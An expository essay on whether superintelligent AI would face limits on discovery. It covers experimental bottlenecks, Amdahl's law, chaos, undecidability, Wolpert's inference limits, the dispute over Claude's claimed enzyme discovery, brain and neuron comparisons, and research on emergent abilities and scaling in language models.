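In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means millions of copies of an AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks it would speed up science a great deal but would not solve everything within days. An air force that keeps hiring pilots will eventually run out of planes for them to fly, and he expects intelligence to run into shortages of the same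 kind. He lists five things that could hold it back:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take a certain time to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
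- Laws, habits and institutions get in the way. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws rule some things out, such as traveling faster than light.

Amodei expects most of these limits, except the physical laws, to loosen with time. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and a machine could help build a bigger particle accelerator. But some delays will be hard to shorten. He notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years and still not know it.

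Hossenfelder gives an extreme example of missing data. By one calculation, a detector the size of Jupiter would not register a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, in the lifetime of the universe, and any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole. A superintelligence using such a detector would do no better, but it might find other evidence. Physicists have proposed looking for signs of quantum gravity in gamma rays from distant explosions. This approach would work only if some unproven assumptions about nature are right.

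### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further than Amodei. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them. Researchers would have to do many more experiments, and the results would often conflict and require further experiments to resolve. He adds that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would know nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

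That last claim is too strong if it covers ideas as well as knowledge. Paul Dirac predicted antimatter from an equation in 1931, a year before Carl Anderson found it in cosmic rays. But physicists did not know that antimatter existed until Anderson observed it, so Kelly is right that thinking alone did not settle the question.

According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The models could propose designs, but the researchers had to build them to learn which ones worked. Of the nearly 300 they built, 16 produced working viruses. CAS expects finding working designs to get harder for longer genomes, because the number that researchers must build and test rises much faster than the computation needed to generate them.

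Poorly organized data can also hold back a capable machine. Anthropic compares an AI agent working with biological records to a powerful car in an Italian hill town, where the streets are too narrow for the engine to matter. An agent that takes a gene's position from the wrong version of a genome can reach a wrong conclusion even if it reasons perfectly from there.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

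A simple formula gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the time needed for a discovery, and a machine thinks s times faster than people do. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much time a program saves when only some of its steps run faster.

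For example, a ten-year project might consist of seven years of thinking and three years of experiments, so p is 0.7. A machine that thinks ten times faster does the thinking in about eight months and finishes the project in 3.7 years. One that thinks 10,000 times faster does the thinking in about six hours, but the project still takes three years. Even unlimited thinking speed would make the project only 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, times faster.

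| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The result depends heavily on p. A mathematician may spend nearly all her time thinking, while a researcher studying aging may spend most of hers waiting for the mice to age. This fits AI's recent record. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where people can check results fairly quickly, such as mathematics.

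### Better thinkers need fewer experiments

The formula assumes that a better thinker would do the same experiments as everyone else, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had already challenged in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*. He imagines a civilization of very clever people who receive a few images from outside their universe, study each one for a long time, and work out a great deal about the senders' world. He also claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one, by the third frame of a falling apple.

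The apple shows both the strength and the weakness of his argument. At thirty frames a second, it falls about a centimeter farther between the second and third frames than between the first and second. Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory would change that distance by much less than the width of an atom, so the frames could not show which theory was right. But a mind that already had both theories could work out where their predictions differ enough to measure, and look at Mercury's orbit. It would still need the measurements of Mercury, but it could do without many other measurements.

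Suppose one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, and a month-long experiment can show whether that gene is in any group a biologist chooses. If she tests one gene at a time, she will need about 500 months on average, or more than forty years. It is faster to give each gene a different ten-digit number made of 0s and 1s, then run one experiment for each digit position, testing all the genes that have a 1 there. The ten results give the number of the gene that causes the disease. Because she can choose every group in advance, all ten experiments can run in the same month.

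A clever design thus cuts the search from forty years to a month, even though the cells grow no faster. But if every gene is equally likely to be the cause, nobody can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no experiments, since nine can distinguish only 512 possibilities. A superintelligence would also have to wait a month, and could do better only if it had other evidence that ruled out some of the genes.

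If better design cuts the time spent on experiments by a factor of e, the formula for the gain becomes 1 / ((1 − p)/e + p/s). If p is 0.7, thinking speed is unlimited and experiments take a tenth of the time, the whole project goes about 33 times faster, compared with 3.3 times if experiments take as long as before.

Amodei thinks biology has a lot of room for gains like these. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that ten times as many might come if more researchers were talented and creative. He points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, an immune system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took them another 25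 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

But some of those 25 years were lost to missing evidence rather than to the lack of a good idea. In 2005 several groups noticed that pieces of DNA within CRISPR matched the DNA of viruses, an important clue to its role in immunity. They could notice this only because other scientists had sequenced the viruses, and even a cleverer biologist in 1990 would not have had those sequences to compare.

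### Search and chaos

Sometimes people have all the evidence they need and still can't get the answer. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives the example of someone who learns the product of two huge prime numbers. Only one pair of primes has that product, so in a sense she already has the answer. But she won't know the primes until she computes them, which may take far too long.

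Even an enormous increase in speed may not help much. Suppose a chemist can include or leave out each of 60 ingredients in a mixture, and has a program that predicts how well any mixture will work. There are 2⁶⁰ possible mixtures, or about a billion billion. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 37 years to check them all, while one a million times faster would finish in about twenty minutes. But each added ingredient doubles the number of mixtures, so adding twenty would multiply it by about a million, and the faster computer would then need nearly forty years.

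Insight can sometimes make an exhaustive search unnecessary. If each ingredient helps or harms the mixture independently of the others, the chemist can test them one at a time and finish after 60 tests. A mind that noticed this would finish before a faster computer that tested every combination. Most computer scientists believe that some problems of this type have no fast method that works in every case. If they are right, Aaronson's point about how much computation such problems require applies to a superintelligence too.

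Prediction is similarly difficult in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Amodei says that even an incredibly powerful AI could usually predict the motion of three objects under one another's gravity (the three-body problem) only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. The planets' orbits are also chaotic. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error in the Earth's position grows roughly tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 meters today would grow to 150 million kilometers, about the Earth's distance from the Sun, in 100 million years. Measuring the position a million times more accurately, to 15 thousandths of a millimeter, would extend the forecast by only 60 million years.

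People can understand how the planets move even though the motion is chaotic. Astronomers know why errors in their forecasts grow, and they can estimate the chance that two planets will ever collide without being able to say where each will be in the distant future. A machine could also sometimes act instead of making a long forecast. If it controlled a spacecraft's engines, it could correct the course every few days and would not need to predict the next million years.

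### Questions that no procedure can settle

Other limits do not depend on speed. Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can correctly determine for every program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program existed. It could be used to build a second program that uses the first to check whether it will itself stop, then does the opposite. If the answer is "it will stop", the second program runs forever, and if the answer is "it will run forever", it stops. The answer is wrong in both cases, so the first program cannot exist.

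Mathematicians call a problem like this undecidable. It matters in practice because questions about whether a program stops can also be questions about mathematics. For example, a short program could check each even number above 2 and stop if it found one that was not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether the program stops would tell us whether Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false.

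An AGI that runs on a computer cannot get around Turing's result any more than a person can. But the result rules out only a single procedure that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. People can often tell whether a particular program will stop, and a better mathematician can tell for more programs. Undecidability is therefore compatible with a machine knowing many things that people don't.

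Physics may contain such limits too. Hossenfelder describes a proof that nobody could derive some large-scale properties of a particular infinitely large system from the laws that govern its parts, even in theory. No real system is infinitely large, so the proof does not apply directly to real systems. She thinks similar derivations for real systems might still be impossible in practice.

### Processes with no shortcut

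If astronomers ignore the pull of other planets, they can use a formula to calculate where a single planet will be in a thousand years without tracing every orbit in between. Some processes may have no such formula. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is to run it step by step.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who named this property, often uses a row of black and white cells as an example. The first row has a single black cell. A computer works out each cell in the next row from the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbors. If the left neighbor is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left neighbor is black, the new cell is black only when both of the others are white. The rule takes a minute to learn, but the middle column soon looks random. Wolfram conjectures that finding the color of its millionth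 cell takes about as much work as computing all the rows before it. If he is right, a superintelligence with a faster computer would find the answer sooner, but it would have to do about the same amount of work.

Kelly argues that simulating a slow experiment, such as one on growing cells, saves time only by leaving something out. Each added detail slows the simulation down, and he thinks a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body itself. Scientists would also have to check the simulation against real bodies, so they would still have to wait for those bodies to age.

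But scientists rarely need every detail. They can explain the pressure of a gas, for example, without tracing each molecule. Even if a whole process has no shortcut, some facts about it may have one, and finding those facts is a large part of what scientists do. A better mind might find many more. It is also hard to prove that a process has no shortcut, and people may call a process irreducible only because they haven't found one yet.

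### Knowing a world from inside it

Wolpert proves that being part of the world limits what one can know about it. He starts with people observing, predicting, remembering or controlling something. In each case, they can set themselves a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the temperature at noon be 20 degrees?", and answer it. He calls anything that can do this an inference device and describes it by two functions. For each possible history of the universe, one function gives the question the device is set up to answer, and the other gives its answer. A device infers a feature of the world if, for every value the feature could have, some set-up guarantees that the device answers "yes" exactly when the feature has that value.

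It follows that no device can infer everything. Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to a predicting machine so that the lamp turns on if the machine answers "no" and stays off if it answers "yes". She then asks the machine whether the lamp will be on. Either answer will be wrong, however powerful the machine is. Laplace's imaginary mind, which could calculate the whole future, would fail in the same way if it were part of the universe it was predicting.

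Two machines also cannot both be infallible about each other's answers if people can choose each machine's question independently. For example, if the first machine's task is to give the same answer as the second, and the second's task is to give the opposite answer to the first, they cannot both succeed.

These limits do not depend on the laws of physics. Wolpert points out that they would hold even in a finite universe without chaos, where machines could send signals faster than light and solve problems that no ordinary computer can. But the limits are narrow, because although the machine wired to the lamp can't predict the lamp, a bystander who sees the machine's answer easily can. The proof gives no reason to think that a cure for cancer or a theory of consciousness is beyond anyone's reach.

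### The dispute over an enzyme system

A recent claim of discovery shows how hard it can be to separate what thinking contributed from what evidence contributed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced that the company's AI model Claude had found a new system in viruses "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The gene for this enzyme is next to a second gene and a long row of repeated DNA sequences, which resemble the repeats in CRISPR.

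According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 copies of Claude ran the search in parallel for about 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20. One copy noticed the repeats, measured the spaces between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

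In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that the model's main advantage was its ability to read so much DNA closely. Standard programs can search billions of sequences, but only for features specified in advance. Human experts can notice oddities that nobody specified, but they can't read nearly that much data. By the company's account, Claude combined the two abilities by spotting the repeats in the raw sequence.

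It is less clear how new the finding was. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 study had already described the enzyme in one of these viruses, along with an adjacent stretch of DNA that does not code for a protein. By this account, Claude's contribution was to recognize the repeats and propose that they form a single system with the enzyme and the neighboring gene.

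Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already made that connection. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 and had studied them for four years without publishing his findings, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He had also shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper about the enzymes with Claude. Claude's analysis used raw data from a 2022 experiment, which his team had analyzed a year before Claude did. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user's conversations and that its biologists could not see them.

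Mestre does not claim to know that his work reached the model. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*), that he finds it more plausible that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein makes a related point in the same report. Four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists, and he thinks AI is good at finding needles in haystacks when experts direct it.

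Whichever explanation is right, Claude could find the pattern in a day because scientists had already spent years on the laboratory work that produced the data. Some had collected viruses from the sea and soil, sequenced their DNA and put the results in public databases. Others had infected bacteria and recorded the RNA that the viruses produced.

Much of the work also remains. When Anthropic updated its announcement in late October, it still described the system's function as unknown. Biologists have to find out whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses the RNA from the repeats, and how the system benefits the virus. Anthropic says a search like Claude's would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. If the search took two months and working out the function took another three years, cutting the search to 21 hours would shorten the whole project by only about 5 percent. The neuroscientist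 Gustavo Sudre told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

### How close people are to these limits

Kelly asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence is far above human beings, and suggests that people might already be at the maximum. The limits on search, prediction and inference do not support this suggestion, because they apply to every possible mind and do not show how far below them any particular mind is. Wolpert's theorem, for example, also applies to a thermostat, which is far from the maximum of intelligence.

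The physical limit on computing also leaves a lot of room above the human brain. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even if each operation required erasing a thousand bits, the limit would allow several thousand times as many operations for the same energy. Real computers are also far from this limit, and neurons may never get much closer to it.

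The repeats that Claude found are more direct evidence. They were in public databases, but of the people who could have recognized their importance, only a few specialists had noticed them. For that step, biologists were short of attention, not data. Data that scientists already have may contain many more such patterns.

In other fields, people may already be close to the limit of what anyone can learn from the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be true of forecasting elections, and Amodei thinks particle physics may be similar. He doubts that today's physicists would do drastically better with superhuman intelligence, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

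## Whether larger brains and larger models gain new kinds of understanding

A larger mind might only do more of what smaller minds do, such as remembering more facts and following longer arguments, or it might have kinds of thoughts that smaller minds can't have. A child who learns to count to 1,000 instead of 100 has more of the same ability. But when she learns about negative numbers, she can answer questions that made no sense to her before, such as what 3 minus 5 is.

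Deutsch expects larger brains and models to gain only speed and memory. McGinn expects greater size to make no difference to the problem of consciousness. Wolpert suspects there may be levels of understanding above the human one, as there are between a paramecium and a person. Researchers can't examine a brain much more capable than a human one, but they have compared brains of different sizes in animals and in people, and artificial networks of different sizes.

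### Counting neurons in animals

Brain weight is a poor guide to what a brain can do. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but Scientific American reports that the cow isn't any smarter. Biologists have tried to correct for this by comparing each brain's size with the size expected for an animal of that body weight. People rank first by this measure, with brains about 7.5 times as large as expected. But capuchin monkeys rank above the great apes, which behave more flexibly, and African elephants rank with squirrels.

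Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, propose that the number of neurons matters more than the size of the brain or body. To count neurons, they grind up pieces of brain in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, floating in liquid. They stain the nuclei, count those in a few tiny samples, work out what fraction came from neurons, and scale the result up to the whole brain.

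An elephant turned out to have three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators suggest that elephants need so many there to control the trunk and to process the very low sounds they use to communicate. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that people rely on for language and reasoning, weighs twice as much in an elephant as in a person but has a third as many neurons.

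Whales may not be the exception to this account that they once seemed. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has over 37 billion neurons in the main part of its cortex, more than any other mammal studied, including people. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think that counts like this are far too high because they relied on too little tissue. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, compared with 12.8 billion in an earlier study, and they expect a pilot whale to have about 3 billion.

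| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

The elephant figures come from one animal, and the whale figures from half of one whale's brain. Herculano-Houzel also took part in both counts, and both support her hypothesis, so an independent count of a pilot whale's neurons with the same method would help. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth agrees that the number of cortical neurons matters, but he thinks their speed matters too, and elephants' large, widely spaced neurons communicate slowly.

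People have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas and orangutans, the primates that come closest. Only people have mathematics and a language in which they can combine words without limit. This is probably the best evidence that adding more of the same parts can bring something new. But it is a single case, and people also differ from other apes in having a longer childhood and learning far more from one another. For most of their history, people had much the same brains as today but no mathematics, so the extra neurons can't have been enough to produce it.

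### Brain size among people

If size brought new kinds of thought, people with larger brains might show some sign of it. Psychologists have been able to measure the brains of living people accurately since the late 1980s, when they began to use MRI scanners. The first study to compare these measurements with intelligence, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students. (A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.)

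Estimates of the correlation between brain size and intelligence have fallen as the samples have grown. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined results for about 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Even that was probably too high, since *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) notes that the correlation was 0.30 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, repeated the analysis with more than 26,000 people. They again found 0.24 in healthy people and again thought it was somewhat inflated. They also tried every reasonable way of choosing and combining the studies, and got correlations between 0.10 and 0.37.

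Nave and colleagues avoided the problem of unpublished results by committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They used scans of 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and allowed for age, sex, height, social background and ancestry. Brain size had a correlation of 0.19 with scores on a reasoning test and 0.12 with years of education. But the test had only 13 questions and lasted two minutes, and such a crude test tends to hide part of a real relationship. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests instead. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, this gave a correlation of about 0.28 among 18,426 participants.

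These effects are real but small. With a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain is larger than about 84 percent of people's would on average score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points above the mean. Penn Today, reporting on the study by Nave and colleagues, attributes 98 percent of the variation in test performance to factors other than brain size.

Extending this line to a much larger brain would be a mistake. Brain volume typically differs from the average by about a tenth, so a brain three times the average size would be 20 such steps above it. At 3.6 IQ points a step, the line would predict a gain of 72 points. But nobody in these studies had a brain nearly that large, and an elephant's brain is about three times the size of a human's without having more cortical neurons. Even among people, a larger brain doesn't reliably mean more ability. Men have larger brains than women on average, but the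 sexes differ very little or not at all in average intelligence.

The number of neurons varies more between people than brain volume does. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies in which some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. That difference is about as large as the one between an average person and a gorilla, but nobody has found that the people with the most neurons can understand things that the others can't. Pietschnig and colleagues doubt that neuron counts explain much of the difference in intelligence between people.

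The tests could also miss a new kind of thought. They contain only questions their authors could already answer, so a person would get no extra points for having an idea that no one else could follow.

### How much people can hold in mind

Working memory is a more specific limit that a larger brain might relax. Yampolskiy's figure of seven items goes back to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that the true number is closer to four, because people in many of the older experiments could repeat the items to themselves or combine them into groups.

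In a typical experiment, people see several colored squares for a fraction of a second. After a pause, the experimenter shows one of the squares again and asks whether its color has changed. Suppose there were N squares and someone remembers k of them. If the test square is one of those k, she answers correctly. If it isn't, she guesses "changed" with some probability g. She therefore says "changed" with probability

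- H = k/N + (1 − k/N)g when the color has changed, and
- F = (1 − k/N)g when it hasn't.

Subtracting one from the other removes the guesses and leaves k = N(H − F). If a person sees eight squares, notices 60 percent of the changes and reports a change in 10 percent of the trials without one, she remembers 8 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 4 squares.

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested understanding more directly in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* They asked 30 academics to interpret graphs of interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, fertilizer might help plants more in wet soil than in dry soil. In a three-way interaction, that difference might be larger for tomatoes than for beans. Each added variable makes the whole pattern depend on one more thing, so people can't understand it one piece at a time. The academics did clearly worse with four variables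 than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing.

People get around the limit by chunking, which means treating several things as one. In a 1980 study, a student known as S.F. practiced memorizing random digits for more than 230 hours. He was a keen runner, and he learned to hear groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became "3 minutes 49.2 seconds, near world-record mile time." He went from remembering 7 digits to 79. But he could remember only about six letters, because he had learned a better way to group digits without enlarging his working memory.

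Scientific notation can do the same for variables. Whether water flows smoothly through a pipe depends on the water's density, speed and viscosity and on the pipe's width. In the nineteenth century Osborne Reynolds found that engineers can replace these four quantities with one number, the density times the speed times the width, divided by the viscosity. When that number is below about 2,000, the flow is usually smooth.

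However, chunking hides how the combined variables relate to each other. Halford and two collaborators pointed out in 1998 that when people treat speed as a single quantity, they can't consider how it depends on distance and time until they unpack it. And the four variables in a pipe combine into one only because water happens to behave that way. Notation can't combine five variables if the system they describe doesn't allow it.

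A computer can still calculate the answer. Five variables with two possible values each have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a program can measure the five-way interaction by adding half of the results and subtracting the other half. A scientist who reads the result has the right number but may have no feel for what it means. A mind that could hold ten variables at once might find the same pattern obvious. By de Regt and Dieks's test, that mind would understand something the scientist could only calculate. The difference would matter most in fields such as biology, where many causes often act together.

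### Wolfram's bigger brains

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram asks what a brain with 100 trillion neurons, about a thousand times as many as a human brain has, might be able to do. He thinks brains work by finding regularities in the world that let them predict what will happen without tracing every detail. Each useful concept captures one of these regularities, so a bigger brain could use more concepts at once.

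Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words. A bigger brain might manage millions, and Wolfram notes that artificial networks already form millions of internal groupings, most of which have no name. Speakers with more words would need fewer phrases to say what they meant, so they could talk faster. But they would find it harder to express small differences in meaning, much as technical jargon is quick but rigid. People already struggle with nested sentences such as "The letter that the clerk whom the manager hired lost has arrived," and a larger working memory would let speakers follow even deeper nesting.

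Unlike the changes described so far, abstraction might bring a new kind of understanding, because each concept can build on the ones below it. Algebra lets people reason about numbers without knowing which numbers they are, and later mathematicians learned to reason about whole families of algebraic operations. Wolfram has watched people learn his company's programming language, which has commands that act on other commands. They usually spend months or years on particular cases before the general idea makes sense. He expects a bigger brain to reach higher levels of abstraction than people can, since people can move up only one level at a time.

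But Wolfram reports that most higher abstractions don't feel "structurally different" once he understands them. The same patterns of reasoning apply to different things. Some ideas that took centuries to find, including the idea of a universal computer, are easy to explain afterwards. Both observations support Deutsch's view. Wolfram allows for exceptions, such as his discovery that very simple rules can produce very complicated behavior, which shocked him.

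Wolfram's evidence leaves out any abstractions that are beyond him, because he can report only on those he managed to learn. A cat reviewing everything it had ever understood might also find nothing structurally different in it. Wolfram partly accepts this, comparing a person listening to a bigger brain to a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he expects the bigger brain to be able to give people a rough, simplified version of what it means.

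He gives one example of something larger minds might do that people can't. Researchers sometimes make progress by applying an idea from one field to another, such as using relativity theory to think about evolution. A bigger brain, like copies of a network that pool what they learn, could know enough fields to notice connections that no person would. But people could presumably understand such a connection once someone pointed it out.

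### Sudden abilities in larger models

Wolfram also mentions that artificial networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds as they grew, though he doesn't measure any. Researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues listed dozens of tasks at which small models failed almost completely and large ones did well. Arithmetic was one of the clearest cases. The version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10 percent of the time, while the version with 175 billion did so about 80 percent of the time.

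Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
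|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column improves steadily, but someone who looked only at the right-hand column would think the model had suddenly gained the ability to do the task. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

This explains the graphs, but it doesn't settle whether larger models think differently. A model can improve smoothly while switching from one method to another. Scores can't show which method the model is using, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

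For *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a very small network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. At first it memorized the sums in its training data and failed on all others. After much more training, it quite suddenly began to get the new sums right. By then it had learned to turn each number into an angle around the circle and combine the angles, a method that works for every sum. The parts of the network that did this had been forming gradually before the scores jumped.

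Going from a memorized list to a general method is a fairly clear case of gaining a new kind of ability. But the network had the same number of parameters throughout, so the new ability came from more training rather than a larger network.

### Size, training and thinking time

Larger models have usually also had more data, better training methods and more time to work on each problem, so size may not account for all of their improvement. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind compared two language models trained with a similar amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion but learned from more than four times as much text. On a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent and Gopher 60 percent.

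Training methods can matter even more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had given one of its models extra training by trial and error. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, with no added parameters. It also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and corrected mistakes. The shift toward this kind of training helps explain Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, despite being more capable.

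Giving a model more time to work on each problem can make up for smaller size, up to a point. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a small model with extra time could outperform one 14 times as large, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra time helped very little, and training a larger model was a better use of the computation. If that pattern holds more widely, some problems require a bigger or better-trained network, not just more time.

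Researchers still disagree about whether trial-and-error training gives a model new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models try each problem up to hundreds of times. The models trained this way did better on the first try, but with enough tries the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training only made the models quicker to find answers they could already reach. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They report that it solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many tries it had.

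Both experiments were small by the standards of late 2026. The strongest models since then have solved much harder problems, but their developers say too little about how they built them for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from size.

### How to test for a new kind of understanding

A fair test of size would compare networks that differ only in their number of parameters. Researchers would train them in the same way on the same data, allow them as much time as they could use, and then look for problems that the large networks solve and the small ones never do.

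A small network might be able to understand a solution to such a problem even if it couldn't find one, so the researchers would also have to teach it. They could give it the large network's solution in short steps, along with worked examples and room for notes, then set it new problems that need the same idea. If small networks learned to solve these, the large one would only have been better at discovery. If every network below a certain size still did no better than guessing, however much it was taught, that would be good evidence that size can bring a new kind of understanding.

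People could take the second half of the same test. A machine would teach them a theory that people had not found, then ask them to predict, without calculating, what it implies in cases they had never seen. Success would show that they understood the theory, but failure would be harder to interpret because a better teacher or another year of study might have helped. With networks, researchers can at least repeat the lesson thousands of times and see whether the scores ever begin to rise.

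## Whether a human life is long enough to learn what discovery requires

A person, unlike a network, has only a few decades to learn. Science keeps growing, and every new scientist starts out knowing none of it. Eventually, learning it might take so long that people have too little time left for discovery, or know too little outside their own specialty to notice what matters. People who study innovation disagree about whether this is already happening.

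### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) starts from Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that people first have to climb the giants' backs, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge grows. Nobody can hand over an expert's knowledge in a day, the way a company can sell a machine or a patent.

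When there is more to learn in a field, a person can study for more years or learn a smaller part of it. In a simplified version of Jones's model, D is the number of years it would take to learn everything behind a technology such as airplanes, which depends on fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. A person who learns a fraction b of this studies for E = b × D years. If D is 20 and she learns half, she studies for 10 years, and two people who learn different halves can design an airplane together. Suppose that for the next generation D doubles to 40 and people are willing to study for 12 years. Each person then studies two years longer than before but learns only 30 percent, so it takes four people to cover everything.

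The first microprocessor took a team of this kind. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

### Evidence from patents and prizes

Jones tested the model on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 and found birth dates for about 55,000 of the inventors on a website that collects public records. To estimate how much knowledge a patent drew on, he counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on.

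| What Jones measured | Change over time | In fields with more knowledge behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years a decade | Almost the same |
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 to 2.33 | Higher |
| Chance that a lone inventor's next patent is in a different field | Down about 6 percent a decade | Lower |

Cheaper travel and communication could also have made teams larger, but they wouldn't explain why inventors who worked alone switched fields less often.

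Surprisingly, inventors in deep fields don't start later than those in other fields. In 31 of 36 categories, the average first patent comes at age 29. Jones counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, which pulls every average toward the middle of that range, but he reports that other age ranges give the same result. Jones argues that people avoid fields that are crowded or slow to learn, until a career in any field pays about the same. They then have reason to train for about as long in each field, so people in deep fields learn a narrower part and work in bigger teams. Drug patents have 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

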